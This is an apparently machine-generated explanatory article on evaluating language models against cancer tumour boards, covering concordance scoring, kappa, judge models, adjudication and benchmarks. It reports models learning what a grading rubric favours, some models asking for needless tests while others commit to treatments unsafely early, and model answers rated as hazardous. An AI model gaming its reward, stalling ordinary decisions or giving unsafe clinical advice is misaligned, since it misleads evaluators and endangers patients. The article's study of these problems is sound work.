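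Reinforcement learning improved the readable answers by about 0.2 points. But the reward included the same rubric the researchers used to score the test, so the model may partly have learned what the rubric favours, as in the HealthBench experiments. The results support Li and colleagues' claim that recorded discussions are useful training material, but they do not yet show that the trained model would give better advice to a board outside the collection.

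### What a second board would add

A second, unconnected board could help to separate medical skill from local habit. GatorOnco matched the Florida oncologists in 73 of the 79 test cases, and the best of the other models matched them in 68. Suppose the second board reviewed the same cases using the same notes. If it agreed with GatorOnco in 66 cases and with the other model in 65, most of the original lead would probably have come from learning the Florida oncologists' preferences. If the counts were 68 and 63, GatorOnco would still lead by five cases and would have learned something that other specialists share.

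The comparison with an untrained model matters because any model's score may fall when it is tested against a new board. MEREDITH's score would almost certainly drop somewhat, given how often the Berlin and Heidelberg boards differed. For Li and colleagues' model, the equivalent test would use a hospital that contributed no recordings to the training set.

The second board should share no members with the first and should not have advised the developers. Ideally, it would also work in a different region or country, although differences in drug supply and insurance would then make the result harder to interpret.

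### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology had this problem. It combined language processing with a knowledge base that experts maintained by hand, so it was not a modern language model. IBM developed it with specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, and from 2015 sold it to hospitals in several countries. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) describes more than four years of training on US guidelines and clinical experience. Watson sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended".

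Doctors elsewhere soon compared it with their own boards. Two studies came from the same hospital in Incheon, South Korea: Kim, Woo and colleagues (2019), *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer*, and Choi, Chung and colleagues (2019), *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology*, on advanced stomach cancer. In China, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*, studied stomach cancer in Qingdao, while *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* covers patients in Shanghai. Wu and colleagues give these rates of agreement:

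| Study | Patients | Board's choice was "recommended" | "Recommended" or "for consideration" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Incheon | 69, colorectal | 46.4% | 87% |
| Choi and colleagues, Incheon | 65, stomach | 41.5% | 87.7% |
| Tian and colleagues, Qingdao | 235, stomach | 43% | 54.5% |
| *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making*, Shanghai | 250, colorectal | 80.8% | 91% |

In breast cancer the range was even wider. A tumour board in India agreed with Watson in 93% of cases, according to *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*. Watson agreed with the doctors' treatment decisions in 59.5% of cases at the Bangkok hospital and 23.2% in one Korean study. Wu and colleagues give 23.2% as the lowest result for any cancer, but their table includes a result of 11.9% for a group of 42 Chinese stomach cancer patients.

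Many disagreements had little to do with medical skill. For 102 Chinese patients with metastatic breast cancer, Watson's recommendations agreed with the board's in 27.5% of cases. In 40.5% of the disagreements, Watson recommended a class of drugs unavailable in China. In another 43.2%, it recommended a single chemotherapy drug where the board wanted a combination, which is a difference of medical opinion. In South Korea, agreement on metastatic colorectal cancer fell from 64.2% to 20.3% after insurers began to pay for newer biological drugs, because Watson still recommended the older regimens.

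These studies show that a system's agreement with one country's doctors is a poor guide to its agreement with another's. They cannot establish how much of the gap came from Memorial Sloan Kettering's habits, because specialists in New York did not review the same Korean and Chinese cases.

Zhou and colleagues found that seven of the nine studies in their analysis either did not use blinding or did not describe it. They argue that this would not have affected the results, but a US study of 88 breast cancer cases in Wu and colleagues' review gives reason to doubt that. Oncologists with little experience of breast cancer agreed with Watson in 62.5% of cases without its help and in 87.9% with it. Breast cancer experts agreed with it in 80.8% of cases either way. A board that sees the model's answer before deciding may therefore move towards it, especially if its members are unsure. Evaluators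 can prevent this by recording the board's decision before anyone opens the model's answer.

### What a report needs to disclose

*Extension of the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research Guideline* describes TRIPOD-LLM as a reporting guideline for studies that develop or evaluate language models. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied the TRIPOD-LLM checklist to published studies and found that information about the data, model set-up, prompts and code was often missing. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* (2026) covers eight studies, none of which published its prompts in full.

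The first two items below fall within these areas of TRIPOD-LLM. The others follow from the problems described above, and a tumour-board test needs them whether or not a checklist includes them.

- The dates of the cases, the date on which the model's training data ends, whether the cases were ever public, and what the evaluators removed from the notes.
- The exact model version, settings and run dates, the full prompt, how many prompts the evaluators tried, and on which cases.
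- Whether web search was on and, if so, a record of the queries and the pages opened.
- Which hospitals, boards or annotators helped to train or adjust the model, and any connection between them and the test board.
- Who set each reference answer, from which source, and whether they had seen the model's answer first.
- Each author's part in building the model, choosing the cases and grading the answers, along with funding and employment.

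## Scoring agreement

A concordance of 85% means that someone judged 85 of 100 pairs of free-text recommendations from the model and the board to match. Because the choice of scale affects the score, evaluators need to fix the matching rules before they see any answers. They also need a measure that shows when a model is simply repeating the board's most common treatment.

### From category to drug regimen

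Suppose the woman with rectal cancer returns three years after her operation with tumours in her liver and lungs. She has already had oxaliplatin, and her cancer has a mutation in the KRAS gene. Her board recommends FOLFIRI (folinic acid, fluorouracil and irinotecan) with bevacizumab, an antibody that stops tumours from growing new blood vessels. A model recommends FOLFIRI with cetuximab, an antibody that blocks a growth signal at the surface of cancer cells. The KRAS mutation keeps that signal switched on inside the cell, so adding cetuximab would cause side effects without helping her.

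| Level of comparison | Board | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | Systemic therapy | Systemic therapy | Match |
| Chemotherapy | FOLFIRI | FOLFIRI | Match |
| Full regimen | FOLFIRI + bevacizumab | FOLFIRI + cetuximab | Mismatch |

Under the Tübingen rules, this answer would count as a match. The drug-overlap formula from GatorOnco's training would give it 0.75, because three of the four drugs on each list are the same. An overlap formula gives the same score whether the differing drug is a harmless substitute or useless. Evaluators who compare regimens can solve this by listing in advance the drugs that would be wrong for each patient and counting any answer that includes one as a mismatch.

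In *Precision oncology meets Generative AI*, two blinded reviewers graded answers for 99 patients with gastrointestinal stromal tumours, a rare cancer of the digestive tract. They scored five parts of each answer, including the order of treatments and the choice of drugs. ChatGPT-5 averaged 0.901 out of 1, but agreed perfectly with the tumour board in only 52.5% of cases. These figures are compatible because a model that got each part right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would get all five right in only 59% of cases (0.9⁵).

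Broad categories also cause problems. Jo and colleagues categorised each plan by its first treatment, so they counted immediate surgery as a different answer from chemotherapy followed by surgery, even though both plans included removing the tumour.

The same rule also combined two different uses of chemotherapy. The Bundang board recommended it for 64 of 77 newly diagnosed patients. Surgeons later judged only 20 of the 77 patients' tumours unresectable because of their position against the blood vessels, so at least 44 of the 64 had resectable or borderline tumours. The board presumably wanted to shrink some of these tumours before surgery, while in other patients the cancer may already have spread. *Concordance between GPT-4 and a multidisciplinary tumor board in pancreatic cancer* used separate categories for treatment before surgery and palliative drug treatment.

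### Several acceptable answers

When a board lists several options, evaluators can accept any of them, as the Tübingen team did. But a model may also list several. In the Augsburg test, ChatGPT 4.0 proposed a median of three treatments per case and the board one, according to *Large language model processing capabilities of ChatGPT 4.0*. If any overlap counts as agreement, longer lists give the model an advantage, as they did for MEREDITH. With nine equally likely categories, one random guess would match a board's single choice 11% of the time, and three different guesses 33%.

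Evaluators can remove this advantage by asking the model for one first choice. They can report how often that choice was the board's preferred treatment and how often it was any treatment the board listed. For the woman's original tumour, her board preferred total neoadjuvant therapy, so a choice of short radiotherapy and surgery would count only towards the second figure.

The board's recommendation for her also depended on a missing laboratory result. A model that recommended total neoadjuvant therapy without mentioning that result would have given only part of the board's answer. Evaluators could count this as a partial match, or run the case twice, once with each possible result.

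### Blinding the coders

Coders, who sort the recommendations into categories, may judge an answer differently if they know a model wrote it. Writing style can reveal the source even after names are removed, because boards tend to write clipped notes and models tend to write full sentences. To hide this difference, an assistant can first copy every recommendation into the same short form, with fields for the treatments, their order and the drugs.

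This form should leave out the model's explanation, because a persuasive one could lead a coder to accept a doubtful match. Jo and colleagues examined the explanations for four selected cases and found them fluent and clinically phrased whether or not the recommendation matched the board's. Coders should also classify each recommendation separately, in random order. If they see the board's and the model's answers side by side, they may apply a category too loosely to make the two match.

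Two coders should work independently and report their initial agreement rate, before they discuss any differences. Capobianco and colleagues used two blinded coders but do not give this figure. If the coders initially disagreed on even 10 of a model's 100 answers, the disagreements would outnumber the six cases separating GPT-4o-mini from the larger models.

*Assessing the accuracy of the GPT-4 model* reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.950 for its three raters. Alpha is high when raters put cases in a similar order, and it does not change if one rater always scores one point lower than the others. The share of identical decisions and kappa are more informative when raters choose between match and mismatch.

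### Language models as judges

Grading takes up specialists' time, so many researchers have a language model do it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, tested how well this works. They used the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer that starts behind the nose, from two Chinese hospitals. From these they built 941 tasks, covering care from the first tests to follow-up, and 17,688 grading criteria. A language model then graded the answers of 30 other models.

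To check the judge, three physicians graded 108 of the answers from 12 cases, without knowing which model had written each answer or how the judge had graded it. The judge agreed with the physicians on 80.1% of the criteria, and the physicians agreed with one another on 84.0%.

| What the criteria assess | Judge and physicians | Physicians among themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the decision | 76.3% | 77.6% |
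| Use of the evidence | 77.7% | 77.9% |
| Assessment of the patient's current state | 69.0% | 69.3% |
| Faithfulness to the record | 84.8% | – |
| Respect for safety limits | 91.2% | – |
| All criteria | 80.1% | 84.0% |

The judge did almost as well as a physician on the first three rows, so most of the overall gap must come from faithfulness and safety. If the 12 cases had the same mix of criteria as the full benchmark, the physicians agreed with one another on about 97% of the faithfulness and safety criteria, and the judge agreed with them on about 89%. The judge may therefore have been least able to replace a physician at spotting invented facts and unsafe advice. The 97% and 89% figures are back-calculated from a small sample, and none of the percentages are corrected for chance.

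Tumour-board tests could score omissions and errors differently, as Zhang and colleagues did. For decisions, they gave 1 point for a criterion that the answer met, 0.5 for one it partly met, 0 for an omission and −0.5 for an error. On treatment decisions, the 30 models omitted what a criterion required 19.3% of the time and contradicted it only 3.2% of the time. A plain count of mismatches would not distinguish a model that omits the chemotherapy given alongside radiotherapy from one that recommends the wrong operation.

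The wording of the question also affected the scores. When the researchers replaced each specific question with a general request to assess the patient and decide the next step, decision quality fell for all 30 models, by a median of 10.5 points. Scores from two tests are therefore hard to compare if the prompts differ, even if the grading is identical.

A judge can distort a comparison between models even if it treats them equally. Suppose it misclassifies 10% of true matches and 10% of true mismatches. A model with a true concordance of 85% would then score

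0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 78%

and a model with a true concordance of 80% would score 74%, so the gap shrinks from five points to four. If the judge instead prefers one model's style, it can create a gap where none exists. To detect both problems, clinicians can check a random sample of the judge's matches and mismatches for each model.

### When one treatment dominates

The Bundang board chose chemotherapy in 77 of 107 cases, so a program that always answered "chemotherapy" would match the board in 72.0% of cases. A model's concordance is weak evidence of its ability unless it exceeds this majority-class baseline.

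Jo and colleagues tested four models through their public websites between November 2025 and May 2026, with web search and memory switched off. They asked each model about every case four times, in a new session each time. They scored both the model's first answer and its most frequent answer, leaving out cases in which two answers tied.

| | First answer | Most frequent answer | Average of four runs | Kappa, first answer | F1 for surgery, first answer |
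|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78/107 (72.9%) | 70/101 (69.3%) | 64.3% | 0.434 | 0.520 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73/107 (68.2%) | 66/97 (68.0%) | 62.9% | 0.369 | 0.510 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72/107 (67.3%) | 76/102 (74.5%) | 72.4% | 0.286 | 0.444 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52/107 (48.6%) | 65/98 (66.3%) | 59.3% | 0.115 | 0.400 |
| Always "chemotherapy" | 77/107 (72.0%) | – | 72.0% | 0 | 0 |

On first answers, only GPT-4o beat the baseline, by one case. Gemini 3 Pro's 74.5% is the highest result in the table, but it excludes five tied cases. If the board chose chemotherapy in all five, the baseline for the other 102 cases would be 70.6%. If it chose chemotherapy in none of them, the baseline would be 75.5%, higher than Gemini's score. Averaged over all four runs, Gemini matched the board in half a case more than the baseline did.

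That does not make the models as useless as a program that always gives the same answer. GPT-4o's published scores fit only one set of counts for its first answers:

| | Board's choices | GPT-4o's choices | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 25 | 25 | 13 |
| Chemotherapy | 77 | 69 | 61 |
| Other | 5 | 13 | 4 |
| Total | 107 | 107 | 78 |

GPT-4o matched the board in 16 fewer chemotherapy cases than the constant answer did, but in 17 more of the other cases. It recommended surgery for about half of the patients for whom the board chose surgery, and for 12 patients for whom the board chose something else.

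The F1 score measures this ability for one category at a time:

F1 for surgery = 2 × matches on surgery ÷ (model's surgery choices + board's surgery choices)

GPT-4o's F1 is 26 ÷ 50 = 0.52, where 1 is a perfect score. A model's F1 falls if it misses patients who need surgery or recommends surgery for too many others.

F1 is much less useful for chemotherapy, the most common category. Always answering "chemotherapy" would give an F1 of 0.837 for that category, slightly higher than the best model's 0.836. All four models did worse on surgery than on chemotherapy, and surgery is the harder decision to reverse.

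### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa summarises agreement across all the categories in one number, correcting for the agreement expected by chance. For example, it can measure how closely a board and a model agree when each chooses between chemotherapy and some other treatment for 100 patients.

| | Model: chemotherapy | Model: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board: chemotherapy | 66 | 6 | 72 |
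| Board: other | 19 | 9 | 28 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

They agree in 66 + 9 = 75 cases. If the model had handed out its 85 chemotherapy recommendations at random, the expected agreement would have been

0.72 × 0.85 + 0.28 × 0.15 = 65.4%

Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

kappa = (0.75 − 0.654) ÷ (1 − 0.654) = 0.28

A concordance of 75% sounds respectable, but this model found only 9 of the 28 patients who needed something other than chemotherapy.

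Two tests with similar concordance can have very different kappas. In *Concordance between GPT-4 and a multidisciplinary tumor board in pancreatic cancer*, GPT-4 matched the board in 73.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.64. GPT-4o's first answers at Bundang matched in 72.9%, with a kappa of 0.43. The published figures imply chance agreement of about 26% in the pancreatic study and 52% at Bundang, where one category dominated.

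Kappa also depends on how a model divides its answers among the categories. When the pancreatic study repeated its test after giving GPT-4 the abstracts of 41 articles, the number of matches stayed at 33 but kappa fell to 0.61. At Bundang, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest concordance for most frequent answers but the second-highest kappa, 0.356. Reporting the full table of board choices against model choices is therefore safest, because readers can calculate any of these measures from it.

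### Unstable answers and shared misses

The Bundang rankings also depended on which of a model's four answers counted. GPT-4o ranked first when scored on its first answers but second when scored on its most frequent ones. Two runs of GPT-4o gave the same recommendation in 67.8% of cases on average, compared with 87.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

A doctor who asks a question once gets one of these answers at random, so the average agreement over all runs best describes what she can expect. Averaging also keeps the tied cases. Scoring the most frequent answer is right only for a system that queries the model several times and takes a vote.

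All four models missed the same 17 cases on their first answers. If they had missed cases independently, at the rates in the table, they would have had only one or two misses in common. The 17 cases also make up more than half of GPT-4o's 29 misses. Agreement among several models is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent opinions.

Nine of the 17 patients had borderline resectable tumours and eight had resectable ones. The odds of a shared miss were about seven times as high for pancreatic cancer as for bile duct cancer, although the confidence interval runs from 2 to 27. The models may share a weakness in judging who can have surgery. The first-treatment rule may also have counted some small differences in treatment order as mismatches. Jo and colleagues did not repeat this analysis with the most frequent answers, so the models may have missed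 some of the 17 only on the first attempt.

### How many cases a comparison needs

As in McNemar's test, only the cases in which just one of two models matches the board help to separate them. Let d be the number of such cases among n patients. If both models have the same total, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them is approximately

± 1.96 × √d ÷ n

For GPT-5 and GPT-4o, which tied on the 100 Tübingen cases, d lies between 8 and 30. The interval is therefore ±5.5 percentage points if d is 8 and ±10.7 if d is 30. Both intervals are consistent with GPT-5 being 5 points better or worse than GPT-4o. Capobianco and colleagues could make the interval exact by publishing d.

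A similar formula gives the number of cases needed to detect a real gain. If D is the share of cases in which only one model matches and g is the gain, a test with an 80% chance of detecting it needs about

n = (1.96 × √D + 0.84 × √(D − g²))² ÷ g²

For a gain of 5 points, the answer depends heavily on D:

| Cases in which only one model matches | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 8% | 250 |
| 15% | 470 |
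| 30% | 940 |

In the middle row, the better model would match the board when the other model didn't in 10% of cases, and the reverse would be true in 5%. A test with 100 cases would detect this gain of 5 percentage points only about a quarter of the time.

Four runs on 107 patients produce 428 answers but still cover only 107 clinical decisions. Treating the answers as 428 separate cases would make the confidence interval too narrow. Zhang and colleagues faced the same problem because many patients contributed several tasks, so they calculated their intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of patients, keeping each patient's tasks together.

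### How high a score can go

A model that always gave the right recommendation would still lose points whenever the board was wrong. Under some strong assumptions, the agreement between two boards can be used to roughly estimate how many points it would lose.

Suppose every case has two options, one of them right. Two boards each choose correctly with probability p, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement a is

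a = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p, and assuming that the boards are right more often than not, gives

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) ÷ 2

If the boards agree in 82% of cases, each board's accuracy, p, is (1 + √0.64) ÷ 2 = 0.90. A model that is always right would then match either board 90% of the time. A model as accurate as the boards, with errors independent of theirs, would match either one 82% of the time. So a concordance of 82% would not show that the model was worse than a board.

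The assumptions rarely hold in practice, and the error can be large:

- **Cases differ in difficulty.** Suppose both boards are always right in 64% of cases and can only guess in the other 36%. They still agree 82% of the time, but each is right in only 82% of cases, so a perfect model would score 82% instead of 90%.
- **Boards share mistakes.** Suppose an outdated guideline leads both boards to the same wrong answer in 5% of cases, and they err independently in the rest. With 82% agreement, a perfect model would score 85%. A model that had learned the same outdated guideline but was otherwise perfect would score 90%.
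- **One board may be better than the other.** If one is right 95% of the time, 82% agreement means that the other is right about 86% of the time. The agreement rate alone cannot identify the better board.
- **There are usually more than two options.** Two boards can then be wrong in different ways, and agreement can fall below 50%, where the formula has no solution. The German and Austrian sarcoma boards, with 31% agreement, are an example.

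Even if all the assumptions held, a small sample would leave the ceiling uncertain. If two boards agreed on 41 of 50 shared cases, the 95% interval for their agreement would run from about 71% to 93%, and the ceiling could be anywhere from 83% to 96%.

In some cases no option is clearly right, so a board's "accuracy" has no meaning. A comparison like BEACON's, which scores the model against two boards and the boards against each other, still works because it requires no assumption about who is right.

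## Judging disagreements between model and board

When a model's recommendation differs from the board's, the disagreement has four possible readings:

- the model made a mistake;
- the board made a mistake;
- both recommendations are acceptable;
- the board knew something that the model's case notes left out.

Concordance counts all four kinds of disagreement against the model. In Tübingen, GPT-5 and the board disagreed in 15 of 100 cases. Suppose outside experts had reviewed those 15 and found five mistakes by the model, three by the board, five cases with two acceptable answers and two in which the notes lacked a decisive fact. Only five of the 15 disagreements would then be known errors by GPT-5.

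### How to adjudicate a disagreement

Reviewers should not know which recommendation came from the model. Both are already in the short form that the coders used, so an assistant only has to label them A and B in random order. The reviewers should work at other hospitals, because the board's own colleagues may remember the patient or share the board's habits. At least two of them judge each case independently, in four steps:

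1. They read only the notes that the model received and mark each recommendation as acceptable or unacceptable. Both can be acceptable, and both can be unacceptable.
2. They compare each recommendation with the guideline in force on the day the board met, and look in the notes for a good reason to depart from it.
3. If they find a recommendation unacceptable, they grade the harm it could cause, with one grade for severity and another for likelihood.
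4. The evaluators reveal any decisive fact that the board had and the notes lacked, and the reviewers judge the case again.

The new fact may reveal which recommendation is the board's, so the reviewers need to submit their first verdicts before they see it. The first verdict shows whether the model's answer was reasonable given the information it had, and the second, given after the reviewers see the new fact, shows whether that answer would have been right for the patient.

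Reviewers should also judge some cases where the model and the board agreed. If they see only disagreements, they will expect to find a mistake in each one. Judging agreements can also reveal mistakes that both made.

### An invented case

A surgeon has removed a 64-year-old man's colon cancer, which had spread to nearby lymph nodes. The board recommends capecitabine alone to lower the risk that the cancer returns. The model recommends CAPOX, which adds oxaliplatin. His notes describe him as fully active and mention diabetes.

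The guideline in force recommends an oxaliplatin combination for patients who can tolerate it. Working from the notes, both reviewers accept CAPOX and reject capecitabine alone because it protects a fit patient less. They grade the possible harm as severe but unlikely, since most such patients would do equally well on either treatment. If the review ended here, the evaluators would record a mistake by the board.

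The evaluators then show the reviewers a line from the minutes saying that the patient's diabetes has left him with numb feet and that he has fallen twice. Oxaliplatin can damage nerves permanently. The reviewers now accept capecitabine alone and reject CAPOX, rating its harm as moderate but likely. The evaluators conclude that the board knew something the notes left out. The model's answer was reasonable given the information it had, though it could have asked about nerve damage before recommending oxaliplatin to a man with diabetes.

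Small changes to the case lead to the other three readings.

| Change | Reading |
|---|---|
| The model's notes mention the numb feet | The model made a mistake |
| He has no nerve damage, and the board had no other reason to leave out oxaliplatin | The board made a mistake |
| He has no nerve damage, and the board recommends FOLFOX, another combination with oxaliplatin | Both recommendations are acceptable |

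If the reviewers still disagree after discussing a case, the evaluators can report it as unresolved. A forced consensus would hide the uncertainty.

### When the board departs from the guideline too

*ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* (Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues, 2026) checked both the model's and the board's recommendations against German guidelines. The 30 patients had undergone surgery for pancreatic, stomach or colorectal cancer in Brandenburg an der Havel, and the board had to decide what should follow. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 the guidelines, ran each case three times and used the majority answer.

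For each patient, the researchers used the guideline version in force when the board met. This mattered because the German guidelines for colorectal and stomach cancer both changed during the study period. A surgical oncologist compared the model's answers with the guideline without knowing what the board had recommended.

The model and the board each followed the guideline completely in 21 cases, including 17 in which both did. The rest of the table can be calculated from these counts.

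| | Board followed the guideline | Board departed from it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model followed the guideline | 17 | 4 | 21 |
| Model departed from it | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Total | 21 | 9 | 30 |

If their departures had been unrelated, the model and the board would both have departed in about 2.7 cases. They both departed in five, and chance alone would produce five or more about 6% of the time. Krollmann and colleagues suggest that these were difficult cases where doctors have some discretion. The overlap fits that explanation, but 30 patients are too few to establish it.

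The researchers called a departure from the guideline major if it changed the main treatment, and minor if it changed only a detail such as the length of treatment. The model made five major departures. The board had also departed from the guideline in four of these cases, leaving one in which the model departed and the board did not. One such failure in 30 cases is reassuring, but the true rate could be as high as 17%.

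In 90 individual runs, the model made 14 major departures. Six concerned patients for whom the guideline allows either further treatment or surveillance, so some of these may have been acceptable. Another four left out further treatment for patients with relevant risk factors, which is a more serious concern.

In four cases, the model followed the guideline and the board did not. These cases do not show that the model gave better advice, because the study has information on other illnesses for only nine of the 30 patients. The model may have followed the guideline because its input included no reason to depart from it.

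### Grading the board and the model in Split

Experts can also grade the board's decisions directly. Viculin, Vrdoljak and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Reasoning Models Versus Human Multidisciplinary Teams in Lung Cancer Decision-Making*, did this for 100 consecutive lung cancer cases at the University Hospital of Split, Croatia. They gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 and a DeepSeek model the documents prepared for each meeting, but not the board's conclusion. Two oncologists from other hospitals then graded the results from 1 to 5.

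| | Board, overall grade | GPT-5, average grade | GPT-5, treatment only | DeepSeek, average grade | DeepSeek, treatment only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 cases | 4.14 | 4.90 | 4.82 | 4.56 | 4.18 |
| Last 50 cases | 4.34 | 4.79 | 4.46 | 4.54 | 4.20 |

The researchers conclude that GPT-5's recommendations were better than the board's. However, the oncologists gave the board a single overall grade, while each model's average combines separate grades for further scans, further pathology tests and treatment. The models scored close to 5 for scans and pathology, which raised their averages. When grades bunch near the top of a scale (a ceiling effect), they are also of little use for judging which answer is better.

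On treatment alone, GPT-5's lead in the last 50 cases shrinks from 0.45 to 0.12 points, and DeepSeek falls below the board. This comparison is imperfect too, because the board's grade covers more than treatment.

The blinding was probably incomplete. The researchers removed the source labels, but the oncologists had to give the board a different kind of grade, so they presumably knew which text was the board's. The models also wrote in a prescribed format with sections and guideline references, which would have made their answers easy to recognise.

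Before discussing their grades, the two oncologists gave the board the same grade in only 30.7% of cases, with a weighted kappa of 0.17. One gave the board an average of 4.26 and the other 3.30, a larger gap than GPT-5's lead over the board in either half of the study. The researchers attribute the low kappas to ceiling effects. That may explain the low kappas for the models, but the board's grades were more spread out.

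The lowest-graded answers are more informative than the average grades. For treatment or overall usefulness, GPT-5 was graded 2 or lower in three cases and DeepSeek in 16. One answer recommended nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, for a patient with an aortic aneurysm and a blood clot, without discussing the risk to the blood vessels. Several others proposed aggressive treatment when the stage was uncertain, without first recommending a test to confirm it. The researchers did not analyse the board's worst decisions in the same way, so the study cannot show whether the models made serious mistakes more often than the board.

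### Choosing a treatment before a test result arrives

The Oncology Decision Boundary Benchmark separates failures like these from less serious ones. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used it to test nine models on 2,005 questions, with 1,586 derived from the US NCCN guidelines and 419 from published reports of colorectal cancer cases. The correct answer is the guideline's next step or the treatment the reported patient received. The benchmark therefore does not measure agreement with a tumour board, but evaluators can use its failure types to sort a model's disagreements with one.

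A program that uses no language model assigns 14 failure labels, two of which cover technical faults. Five of the other 12 could apply to the woman with rectal cancer, before her operation or after her cancer returned.

| Type of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Acting when information is missing | Recommending radiotherapy and surgery without asking for the mismatch repair result |
| Stopping without need | Asking for a scan that would not change her treatment |
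| Choosing the wrong pathway | Treating her as if the tumour were in the colon |
| Recommending a drug that the case rules out | Giving cetuximab despite the KRAS mutation |
| Choosing a different drug combination | Giving FOLFOX when the reference answer is CAPOX |

Two disagreements could each count as one mismatch in a concordance score but differ greatly in how much harm they can do. If CAPOX and FOLFOX suit a patient with rectal cancer equally well, choosing one instead of the other does her little harm, and her doctors can switch later. If she has radiotherapy and surgery before anyone knows that her tumour lacks mismatch repair, she may permanently lose her rectum when immunotherapy could have worked.

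A simple calculation shows when a model should wait. Let p be the chance that the missing result would change the treatment, H the harm of giving the wrong treatment and d the harm of the delay. Waiting is better when

p × H > d

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a missing test result would change the treatment, and that the wrong treatment would do 100 times as much harm as waiting for the result. The expected harm of acting now is then five times the harm of waiting, so the model should ask for the result. If the result could not change the treatment, asking would only cause delay. A fair scoring rule would therefore deduct the most for acting too early, less for a needless request, and nothing for choosing another acceptable drug.

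Two models committed to action too early much more often than the rest. GPT-5.5 did so in 20.6% of the guideline questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in 20.9%, compared with 4.2% to 7.7% for the other seven models. Neither was more accurate overall, with GPT-5.5 ranking sixth on the guideline questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview last. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped to ask for more evidence 155 times, while its successor did so only four times.

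Zhang, Li and colleagues blame training that rewards decisiveness. That is plausible, but they tested only finished models and did not vary the training.

The benchmark also favours cautious models. By the researchers' count, 84% of the guideline questions require the model to ask for more information. A model that always asked would never commit too early, just as a program that always answered "chemotherapy" did well at Bundang. The seven cautious models acted on 5.2% to 9.0% of questions, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.5 and 33.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Much of the difference in unsafe commitments may therefore come from how often the models acted.

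Another problem with the 84% is that it includes 920 questions about points where the guideline permits two or more treatments. The researchers describe the task in these questions as choosing the option that suits the patient, but they also count them as questions that require more information. Some of the "unsafe" commitments may therefore have been choices between permitted treatments, and a tumour-board test most needs to distinguish such choices from unsafe ones.

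For 845 questions (42.1%), none of the nine models gave a correct answer. The share was 35.7% for guideline questions and 66.4% for case-report questions. Doctors tend to publish unusual cases, as the researchers point out, so a model can fail the case-report questions by recommending standard treatment.

Two oncologists checked the reference answers to 80 of the 845 questions, and both considered the answer wrong in only two. But only three of the 80 came from case reports, which account for a third of the unanswered questions, so the result for the guideline questions is more reliable. In 348 of the guideline questions, the model had to notice that a particular fact was missing and ask for it. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 24.1% of these correctly.

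### Showing the model's answer to the board

A model can disagree with the board about treatment and still help it, but researchers can only detect this if they show the model's answer to the board. ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?* describes a study of 106 cases in Hyderabad, India, in which the board and ChatGPT assessed the same patients in parallel. That design cannot show whether ChatGPT would have improved the board's decisions.

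In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested two small open models, Gemma-3-12b and gpt-oss-20b, on the cases of 17 patients in Mainz, Germany. The models ran on an ordinary laptop so that patient data never left the hospital. The board first reached its decision as usual, without knowing which cases the models had processed, and then read both models' answers. The ethics committee required this order and allowed the board to change its recommendation only if a model's answer included something the board had overlooked or misjudged.

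The board made a substantial change in one of 17 cases (6%, confidence interval 0% to 29%). It added a missing examination after Gemma flagged an incidental finding on a CT scan that nobody had followed up. The researchers estimate that a later study would need 240 patients to detect an improvement in the board's recommendations.

Measuring concordance would not have shown this benefit. Gemma's first choice matched the board's preferred treatment in only six of the 17 cases, and its reminder about the scan would not have counted as a match.

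Board members also considered Gemma's answer potentially hazardous in 25 of 93 ratings (27%) and gpt-oss-20b's in 14 of 83 (17%). Several members rated each answer, so these percentages are not shares of patients. The members had just agreed on their own plan and knew that a model had written the answer, so they may have judged it more harshly than blinded reviewers would.

The two models had different weaknesses. Gemma misread cases more often. For five patients, gpt-oss-20b required a PET-CT scan before recommending anything further, while the board requested this scan for only one patient. Some members complained that the model did not discuss what should happen after the scan. It could have given a plan for each possible result, as the board did for the woman with rectal cancer.

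The order used in Mainz protects the board's first decision from automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's answer. But specialists who have just agreed on a plan may be reluctant to change it, so the study may underestimate how much a model can help. Showing the board the model's answer before the discussion would avoid that reluctance, but the board might then adopt the model's mistakes. The US study of Watson suggests that less experienced specialists may be the most easily swayed.

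Knowing about a comparison seems to influence a board less than seeing the answer does. In Split, the board learned before the last 50 cases that the researchers would compare its decisions with a model's. Its average grade rose from 4.14 to 4.34, which could easily be chance (p = 0.13).

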